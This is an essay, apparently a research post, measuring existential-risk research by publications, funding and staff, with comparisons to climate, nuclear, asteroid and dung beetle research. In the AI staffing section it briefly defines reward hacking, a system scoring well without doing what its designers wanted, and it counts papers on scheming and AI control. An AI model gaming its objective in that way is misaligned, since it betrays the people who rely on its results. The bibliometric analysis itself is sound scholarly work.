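Diplomats seem to have very different priorities. According to Jehn and colleagues, Boyd and Wilson searched the United Nations' digital library in 2020 and found that 69% of its mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war. In the review's data, nuclear war has no cluster of its own and only a handful of papers. In one of these, Pearce and Denkenberger calculate that no country needs more than 100 nuclear weapons for deterrence. Nuclear war also comes up often in the food-security cluster, but mainly as a reason to study emergency food.

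The main reason is the search terms. Scientists and strategists have studied nuclear war since 1945, so they had their own vocabulary, journals and funding decades before Bostrom's paper. In 2019, for example, Coupe and colleagues simulated the climate after a nuclear war, and in 2022 Xia and colleagues used the results to estimate the damage to food supplies. Both studies are relevant to global catastrophe, but neither is in the dataset. TERRA does include some research of this kind.

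Similarly, the field pays little attention to asteroids. A simple explanation is that asteroid specialists, like nuclear ones, have their own community, which holds a regular Planetary Defense Conference. Jehn and colleagues suggest the reason is instead that a large impact is unlikely any time soon and its effects would resemble those of a supervolcano or nuclear winter. But supervolcanic eruptions are also rare, and the food-security cluster has several papers on them.

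Jehn and colleagues are more surprised by the lack of work on ecosystem collapse, given how likely and large the consequences could be. They found a few papers on planetary boundaries and some isolated studies that their search had missed. They also found no studies explicitly about great-power war as a global catastrophic risk, although political scientists have written extensively about such wars.

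They conclude that a danger is more likely to be connected to the field if people have mainly discussed it in the past two decades. Climate change is an exception, since it is an old subject and still comes second. This is partly because the climate cluster consists mostly of work by existential-risk researchers and leaves out most of what climate scientists write about catastrophe. Loose use of the term "existential risk" may also contribute. Only two documents in the cluster discuss what would count as an existential risk from climate change, and one of them includes threats to the survival of a single person or community. If many climate papers use the term this way, the cluster is larger than it should be.

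So the shares by risk are evidence of what people who identify with the field choose to write about, not a measure of how much the world's researchers study each danger. Read that way, they suggest that the neglect of nuclear war is at least partly real, because someone at an existential-risk institute who wrote about it would probably use one of the two terms, and very few such papers turned up.

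Narrower labels might attract some of the missing specialists. In 2017 Schoch-Spana and colleagues proposed the term "global catastrophic biological risk" to focus attention on the largest biological threats, and several biosecurity researchers welcomed it. Jehn and colleagues suggest similar terms for other subjects, such as "global catastrophic food failure". Such labels would work best for new groups. Nuclear specialists have worked without one since 1945 and have little reason to adopt one.

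### What the databases' subject categories show

Sundaram and Mani report that most Scopus results for each of the field's two terms are in the social sciences. Scopus and Web of Science generally assign subjects to journals, and articles inherit them, so the field's many papers on AI, climate and food can be counted as social science if they appear in social science journals.

A journal's category is a poor guide to what its authors studied. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018) has the astronomer Martin Rees and the conservation scientist William Sutherland among its authors, but it appeared in *Futures*, which Scopus counts as a social-science journal. Jehn and colleagues' review is a statistical study of publications, but a database will probably file it under earth science because it appeared in *Earth System Dynamics*. A journal can also belong to several categories, and each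 of its papers is then counted in all of them.

The social sciences' lead therefore mainly reflects where editors will accept work on humanity's survival. Journals of futures studies, policy and risk publish articles that combine several subjects, which a specialist physics or biology journal might not do. The social sciences' lead doesn't mean that most of the authors are social scientists.

The content of the clusters suggests that philosophers are less dominant among authors in general than Cremer and Kemp say they are at the top of the field. This is the best evidence available, because nobody seems to have published data on researchers' degrees, which would settle the question. The most direct way to collect such data would be to look up the doctorates of everyone with at least two documents in the review, which might take a few weeks.

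### Should the field have its own journal?

*Futures* and *AI & Society* appear more often in the review than any other journals, but each is prominent in only one or two of the ten clusters. *Futures* is prominent in "foundations", and *AI & Society* in "AI" and "reasoning and risk". Most of the work on pandemics, food and climate appears elsewhere.

Jehn and colleagues argue that the lack of a shared journal makes research hard to find. They consider *Futures* the closest substitute, but object that its scope is too broad, that many of its articles are paywalled, and that it belongs to Elsevier, a publisher many scientists dislike. They would prefer a journal that is free for authors and readers, perhaps run through the Peer Community Journal.

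They also give two reasons against founding a journal. The field may be too small, and because it is interdisciplinary, its researchers might do better to publish in other fields' journals, where they can build connections. The worry about size seems manageable. If a new journal attracted a third of the field's 150 or so documents a year, it would have about 12 for each quarterly issue, though some of the 150 are books or mention the subject only in passing.

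The second objection is more serious. A climate modeller who publishes in a climate journal reaches colleagues who can check the model, and probably gets more credit from a future employer. A dedicated journal could also draw existential-risk authors away from the journals that nuclear and ecology specialists read, which would widen the gaps in the literature. The new journal would make the existing community easier to follow, but it is hard to see why it would attract people who don't already use the field's terms.

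As an alternative, Jehn and colleagues suggest a curated section for the subject on a preprint server, where researchers post papers before or instead of journal publication. Services such as The Unjournal could then arrange public reviews. This looks like the better first step, because authors could still publish wherever they liked. TERRA already does some of this for papers in Scopus, though it lists them without reviewing their quality.

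### Why AI has most of the staff but a quarter of the papers

AI accounts for about a quarter of the publications but, by the earlier estimates, between half and nearly all of the people. These shares differ mainly because most technical AI safety papers appear at machine-learning conferences, in a literature that hardly overlaps with the one Jehn and colleagues reviewed.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the split in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. AI safety began with philosophical arguments by Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines more intelligent than people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda, then turned these concerns into five engineering problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. An engineer can spend a career on reward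 hacking without mentioning human extinction or citing anyone but other engineers.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and found 2,182 papers on AI safety from 2020 to 2025. The number roughly doubled every year, from about 35 in 2020 to about 1,290 in 2025, and safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers purely on safety at twelve conferences over the same years, although their data lack the 2025 papers from two of the largest, NeurIPS and ICML. They searched a larger collection, but safety makes up about 3% of the total in both studies.

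Jehn and colleagues' data end in 2023, with about 150 documents for the whole field that year. The 1,290 safety papers from 2025 are more than eight times that number, but few of them would pass the review's tests. Silva found that only 11% of safety abstracts mention direct harm to society, compared with 78% of AI ethics abstracts, so most safety authors evidently describe their method and leave out the motive. Even a paper that used the phrase "existential risk" somewhere in its text would mostly cite other machine-learning papers, so it could easily fail the test of shared references.

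Adding all 1,290 papers to the 150 would raise AI's share from a quarter to about nine-tenths. That figure is too high, because Silva's definition of safety includes work on the misuse and security of AI systems, some of which has little to do with existential risk. But if only a tenth of the 1,290 belonged, AI's share would still be about 60%. Adding only technical AI papers would also be unfair, because the search missed research on nuclear winter, asteroids and ecosystems for the same reason. Nobody has counted the papers on every risk by the same standard.

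Even the conference figures are incomplete, because *NeurIPS* and similar venues publish only finished, peer-reviewed papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review limited to peer-reviewed research, notes that this limit excludes a significant part of AI safety, including preprints and forum posts.

The conference authors are also a different group from the staff of AI safety organisations. Roytburg and Miller identified 9,634 people who had written only safety papers, but just 1,233 of them had written more than one. Most of the others are probably students or engineers who usually work on something else. The number of papers can therefore grow much faster than the number of people who specialise in safety.

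These authors seldom work with people who study the social effects of AI. Roytburg and Miller report that 83% of collaborations in their data stay within either safety or ethics. Part of this separation comes from their method, which classifies authors by their papers, so writing a safety paper together makes both authors count more towards safety. The two groups still differ clearly in subject matter. Silva found that only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and argues that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves out harms that Black people already suffer.

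Publication delays may explain a little more of the mismatch between papers and staff. Papers often appear a year or more after the work is done, so as donors shifted money towards AI, the mix of staff would change before the mix of publications.

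## How does the field compare with others that study large risks?

Far more papers cover climate change and disasters than use the field's terms, and a single US nuclear programme costs more than the main funders give to AI safety and biosecurity together. But those funders now promise more for AI safety in a year than NASA requests for protecting the Earth from asteroids. Some popular comparisons exaggerate how neglected existential risk is because they compare a narrow count of one subject with a broad count of another.

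### Human extinction and dung beetles

In 2013 Bostrom published a bar chart comparing how many papers Scopus listed on dung beetles, *Star Trek*, zinc oxalate and human extinction as of August 2012. Human extinction had the fewest. The chart gives no exact counts, but its scale stops at 1,000 papers. Bostrom found it striking that existential risks had received so little academic attention compared with less important topics.

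This search misses relevant work because it looks for a single phrase. Bostrom acknowledged in an endnote, but not on the chart itself, that a great deal of academic work bears on individual risks, although studies of existential risk as such are rare.

A forum post, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019), repeated the comparison in Google Scholar for papers since 2018. It found 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for "human extinction". Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to the extinction search raised its total to 940, and adding phrases about asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. Excluding results that Google Scholar listed only as citations reduced the dung beetle total to 1,080, which was lower than the total for the risks. However, many of the risk papers had nothing to do with existential risk, while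 all the beetle papers in a sample were about beetles.

Shackelford and colleagues replied to the beetle comparison in their account of TERRA, arguing that a search across the whole subject reveals a large, fast-growing literature. Their evidence is the 12,635 publications that matched any of their search terms, though volunteers rejected most of those they read.

*Spatial and temporal trends in dung beetle research* (Hemmings, 2025) has since reported a subject-wide search for dung beetles also, using the scientific names of beetle groups and words such as "coprophagous" (dung-eating) as well as "dung beetle". Scopus returned 3,140 publications. Adding results from Web of Science and an existing library, then removing duplicates, gave a collection of 4,145 articles dated from 1933 to January 2024. The table compares the Google Scholar results with each other, and compares the Scopus result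 for beetles with three counts of the risk literature.

| Papers on risk | Papers on dung beetles | Beetle papers per risk paper |
|---|---|---|
| 449: "human extinction", Google Scholar, 2018 to February 2019 | 1,830 | 4.1 |
| 940: the same, plus the field's two main terms | 1,830 | 1.9 |
| 455 to 586: the field's two main terms, Scopus, up to 2024 | 3,140 | 5.4 to 6.9 |
| 2,313: accepted by at least one TERRA volunteer, Scopus, 2018 | 3,140 | 1.4 |
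| 12,635: everything TERRA's search returned, Scopus, 2018 | 3,140 | 0.2 |

The third row exaggerates neglect because it compares a search for two phrases with a search designed to find a whole subject. The last row understates neglect because it counts thousands of irrelevant papers. The fourth row is the fairest comparison, although its risk count is more than five years older than its beetle count and leaves out the one-fifth of TERRA's database that nobody had assessed. After correcting for both, there would probably be slightly more risk papers than beetle papers. If a paper needed votes from two volunteers to be counted, there would probably still be more beetle papers.

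So the two literatures seem to be roughly similar in size, and Bostrom's chart is better evidence of how often academics used a phrase than of how much they studied the subject. It still supports the narrower claim that few academics in 2012 wrote about human extinction as such. Someone who values studying the risks together could reasonably find that worrying, even if there were plenty of papers on each risk.

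The comparison also doesn't show that dung beetles are studied too much. They bury dung, enrich soil and spread seeds, which Hemmings describes as valuable to farming and ecology. A student can begin useful work on them with a few traps in a national park, according to the 2019 post, whereas there are few reliable methods or courses for studying human extinction. Some of the difference in output may reflect how easy it is to produce a publishable paper. Paper counts also leave out governments, which the post's author thought probably spend far more on preventing human extinction than on beetles.

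"Ecosystem function" became the most common topic in beetle research only after 2000, although Hemmings notes that scientists had been studying the benefits of beetles under other names since the 1970s. A search for the newer term would make this research look more recent than it is, just as a search for "existential risk" does for research on nuclear winter.

### Climate, disasters, nuclear weapons, pandemics and asteroids

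Bostrom compared existential-risk research with subjects he chose because they were trivial. Comparisons with other fields that study large risks are more informative, but official figures for those fields often cover much more than research.

Climate change has by far the largest literature of these fields. One dataset contains about 88,000 climate-related papers published between 2012 and 2020, or roughly 10,000 a year, which is more than 60 times the 150 or so documents that use existential-risk terms in a recent year. Disaster research is smaller. Elsevier counted about 27,000 papers on disaster science for 2012 to 2016, or some 5,500 a year, but many of them concern floods or earthquakes that could never threaten humanity as a whole.

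The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, estimates that the world invested about $1.9 trillion in responding to climate change in 2023, roughly 3,000 times the $630 million that the main funders gave to AI safety and biosecurity in 2025. The two figures are hard to compare because most of the $1.9 trillion paid for things like solar farms and electric cars, which also provide energy and transport that people would have bought anyway.

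Government security programmes are closer in purpose. The US National Nuclear Security Administration had about $2.6 billion in 2024 to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, including by securing dangerous materials. That sum, from a single agency, is about four times the $630 million. US federal spending on biosecurity was about $1.6 billion in 2019, though only a small part targeted the worst pandemics.

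Asteroid defence is probably the cleanest comparison, because it has one main funder and few other purposes. NASA requested roughly $250–300 million a year for it in the mid-2020s, much of it for a space telescope that will search for dangerous asteroids. Philanthropic grants for AI safety totalled about twice as much in 2025.

| Field | Publications per year | People | Money per year | Makeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
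| Existential and global catastrophic risk | About 150 in 2023, using the field's terms | 1,200 to 5,000 FTEs whose main job it is | $630M in 2025, main funders' grants for AI and biological risk | About 25% of authors are women; about 60% are American or British |
| Climate change | About 10,000 in 2012–20, one dataset of climate-related papers | – | $1.9 trillion in 2023, all climate finance | 46% women among IPCC authors and editors chosen in 2025; 51% from developing countries or economies in transition |
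| Disaster risk | About 5,500 in 2012–16, disaster science | – | – | – |
| Nuclear security | – | – | $2.6B in 2024, US programme against the spread of nuclear weapons | – |
| Pandemic preparedness | – | – | $1.6B in 2019, US federal biosecurity | – |
| Asteroid defence | – | – | $250M to $300M in the mid-2020s, NASA requests | – |

The people column is nearly empty because many people spend only part of their time on these subjects, which also makes existential-risk researchers hard to count. Budgets are hard to convert into headcounts because much of NASA's money buys hardware, whereas AI safety grants mostly pay for salaries and computing.

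Dividing the money by the number of papers would be even less useful. An asteroid telescope costs hundreds of millions of dollars and may produce a few dozen papers before it finds anything, but a single early warning could justify the expense.

### Is the field less diverse than others?

Existential-risk research seems to draw on a narrower group of people than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In 2025 the IPCC chose 664 authors and review editors from 111 countries for its next main reports. About 46% are women, up from about a third in the previous cycle, and 51% come from developing countries or economies in transition.

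But governments and other organisations nominate these people, and the IPCC tries to balance sex and region when it chooses among them. Its authors are therefore not a representative sample of climate scientists, who could be much less evenly balanced. The rise from a third to almost half in one cycle is better evidence of how much selection can change the balance. A conference or grant programme on existential risk could make a similar effort, but the balance among everyone who publishes on the subject would change more slowly.

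AI is a fairer comparison for gender, because so many of the field's staff work on it. Women fill about a quarter of new AI jobs, almost the same as their share of authors in Jehn and colleagues' review. One small survey found a far lower share of women in alignment research, which looks unusual even for AI.

AI safety research, a broader literature, is also less concentrated in the United States and Britain than existential-risk research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tracks English-language research on AI. It reports that 21% of AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 have an American author, 12% a Chinese one and 4% a British one. The American and British shares add up to 25% at most, compared with roughly 60% for existential risk.

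Some articles lack information about where their authors work, which lowers every country's share in these figures. An earlier edition covering 2018 to 2023 put the American share at 30%, nine percentage points higher. Moving the period by one year can't explain a fall that large, so most of it probably comes from changes ETO made to its data on authors' employers and to its classification of research. China is second in both editions but barely appears in accounts of the existential-risk community. Chinese researchers evidently write a good deal about making AI safe without joining that community or using its terms.

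Many scientific fields have authors concentrated in rich countries. Hemmings found that even dung beetle research, which needs few resources, comes mostly from Europe and North America. Existential-risk research is unusual in how much of it comes from just two countries.

### What share of AI papers is about safety?

In the latest conference study, Silva put safety at 6.4% of accepted papers in 2025. Silva defines safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, and classifies work on the reliability of ordinary models and most work on social bias separately.

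Two versions of the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sorted the papers using their titles and abstracts. The first assigned each paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, and kept doubtful cases. The second checked the 3,172 possible safety papers more closely and removed nearly a third because safety was only a side issue in them.

Silva then checked samples with a model from another family. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first step, but on only 85% when deciding whether safety or ethics was important enough to a paper. Since about three-quarters of papers passed that test, much of the agreement on it could be due to chance. One of the study's authors also judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and sided with the original model on 73% of them. The yearly totals are probably accurate enough to show rapid growth, but the shares are not precise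 to two decimal places.

Other counts give quite different answers.

| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | Ten AI conferences, 2025 | Dangers from highly capable systems | 6.4% |
| A separate language-model count | ICLR and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, 2026 | Frontier systems and misalignment | 8.3% |
| *Brainrot* | Leading AI conferences, 2025 | A broader range of risks from generative AI | About 12% |
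| ETO | English-language AI research, 2018–2023 | Safety, security and related concerns | About 2% |

*Brainrot* (2026) counts over 2,000 safety papers at leading conferences in 2025. Its largest topic is "information hazards", so its definition evidently includes much that Silva leaves out. The choice of definition affects measured growth even more than the level. In *Brainrot*, safety's share of papers rose by only a third in three years, from 9% in 2022. In the separate count in the table, which covers three conferences, the share rose sixfold, from 1.0% in 2022 to 6.1% in 2025. Growth is slower under a broad definition because it already included many papers on older subjects in 2022, whereas a narrow count starts close to zero and rises as a new topic arrives.

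ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses the broadest definition of safety research but reports the lowest share. Its machine-learning classifier identifies about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, some 20 times as many as Silva found in a similar number of years. Staff developed and tested the definition by labelling articles themselves over several rounds, but the classifier still makes mistakes. The share is low because ETO divides the 45,000 by all English-language research on AI, including huge numbers of papers that apply it to medicine or engineering. Safety is much more common at the leading conferences than in the wider literature.

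The later edition doesn't give a new share, but one can be roughly estimated. The 11,829 American articles are 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles from 2019 to 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine and says they are roughly 10% of all AI articles, which implies about two million in total. Safety's share would then be nearly 3%. The rise from 2% may not reflect growth, because ETO's data changed a lot between editions.

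Few of these papers concern catastrophe. Silva's data contain only 28 papers in six years on scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests, biological risk, and control (keeping an AI system safe even if it is trying to cause harm). That is one in every 2,500 papers at the ten conferences. These four topics make up 1.3% of Silva's safety papers and about 4% of those in the separate count above.

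Interpretability and alignment training could help prevent the same catastrophes, and they make up more than half of Silva's safety papers. Much of the work on scheming or control also appears outside conferences. Citing the 28 papers to show that safety researchers ignore catastrophe is therefore the same kind of mistake as counting only papers on "human extinction".

Most of the recent growth also comes from outside the organisations that describe their work as AI safety. At the three largest machine-learning conferences, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The share of AI papers about safety is therefore a poor guide to the size of the existential-risk community, though it may be a better guide to how much help that community is getting.

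A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the number of researchers making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year, faster than the 21% for technical safety staff. At the more realistic rate of 25% to 35% for safety staff, the two groups would be growing at roughly the same pace.

### Ice cream and the Biological Weapons Convention

The best-known spending comparisons come from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which says that people spend more each year on ice cream than on making sure that new technologies don't destroy humanity. A note in the book cites a market-research estimate of $60 billion for ice cream in 2018. Ord estimated that spending aimed at reducing existential risk was on the order of $100 million, about one six-hundredth as much.

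Ord's total is a judgement, and the ice cream figure is also rough. Later market reports mostly give higher figures, which differ from one another by tens of billions of dollars. But the gap between spending on ice cream and Ord's total is too large for these uncertainties to change the conclusion. Grants for AI safety and biosecurity were $630 million in 2025, about 1% of the $60 billion ice cream figure. The roughly $2 billion that funders promised or expected to promise for those subjects in 2026 would be about 3%.

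The claim also holds under a much broader count that excludes climate change. Adding the US programmes for nuclear security and biosecurity and NASA's asteroid work to the $630 million gives about $5 billion. Spending by other governments probably does not bring the total to the $60 billion spent on ice cream. Including climate finance reverses the result, since it comes to $1.9 trillion, about 30 times the ice cream figure. Ord discusses this in the same note, arguing that much of the money would have gone into energy anyway and that it is unclear how much of it reduces the risk of the most extreme warming.

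The comparison with ice cream makes it hard to argue that the world can't afford to spend more on preventing catastrophes, but it doesn't show that more money would help. If $5 billion bought all the protection that money could usefully buy, it would be no cause for concern that people spend more than that on ice cream. Still, even a well-informed society might spend less on prevention than it should, because people buy ice cream for themselves, whereas the benefits of preventing a catastrophe go mostly to others.

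Ord also compares the annual budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, with the cost of running an average McDonald's restaurant. The treaty's budget was $1.4 million, and the restaurant costs $2.8 million. The budget paid for meetings between member states as well as the treaty's tiny secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, though people often describe it as the unit's budget alone. In 2022 the members agreed to add a fourth post to the unit.

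A more useful comparison is with the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Its budget was roughly €70 million in 2019, more than 50 times that of the biological weapons treaty. Most of the difference arises because the chemical treaty provides for inspections and the biological one has no comparable system, so its secretariat has much less to do. This seems a stronger criticism than the one about McDonald's, because governments chose to provide for inspections for one kind of weapon and not the other.

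Neither budget measures total spending on the danger. The biological treaty's $1.4 million budget pays for one small office, and the United States alone spent about a thousand times as much on biosecurity.

### Green jobs and the choice of comparison

The same problem arises when comparing headcounts. A commenter on McAleese's 2025 count suggested comparing the 1,100 people in AI safety with the number who work on climate change, to show how small the safety figure was. Another replied that officially defined "green jobs" were the wrong comparison because they aren't research jobs.

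The International Renewable Energy Agency counted about 16 million jobs in renewable energy in 2023, nearly 15,000 for each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count. Most of them involve making, installing or running equipment. If people who install solar panels count as working on climate change, engineers who build ordinary safeguards into AI products should probably count as working on AI safety. Comparing the 1,100 with the IPCC's 664 authors and editors would wrongly suggest that AI safety has more staff than climate science. The IPCC's authors are a tiny fraction of climate scientists, and most do the work alongside another job.

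Climate science surely has many more researchers than AI safety, but nobody seems to have counted both fields by the same rule. McAleese's count of AI safety researchers leaves out most academics. The same method applied to climate would count staff at organisations devoted to the subject but leave out most university scientists. That would make climate science look far smaller than it is, which suggests that the AI safety count may also miss many people.

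Broad counts can mislead in a different way. Bostrom worried in 2013 that new money for existential risk would go to relatively minor dangers that established disciplines could study with familiar methods, or to global catastrophes with little chance of ending humanity. On that view, adding up all government spending on floods, outbreaks and cybersecurity would hide the neglect of the worst cases. But some general work also protects against those cases. Disease surveillance could detect an engineered virus as well as a natural one, so excluding it entirely would also be wrong.

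McAleese proposed comparing AI safety with large technical projects. The examples range from Newton working alone on gravity to about 400,000 people working on the Apollo programme. The human genome and physics at CERN each involved a few thousand researchers. The argument is that if a few thousand capable people could sequence the genome, a few thousand might be enough to make AI safe. McAleese got several of the figures from ChatGPT, so they are only illustrations, but the argument does not depend on exact numbers.

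The commenter who had raised climate change replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. The number of people other projects needed is also weak evidence of how many AI safety needs. The genome project had a clear goal and a way to measure how much work remained, while researchers disagree about what would make a very capable AI system safe and how anyone could tell.
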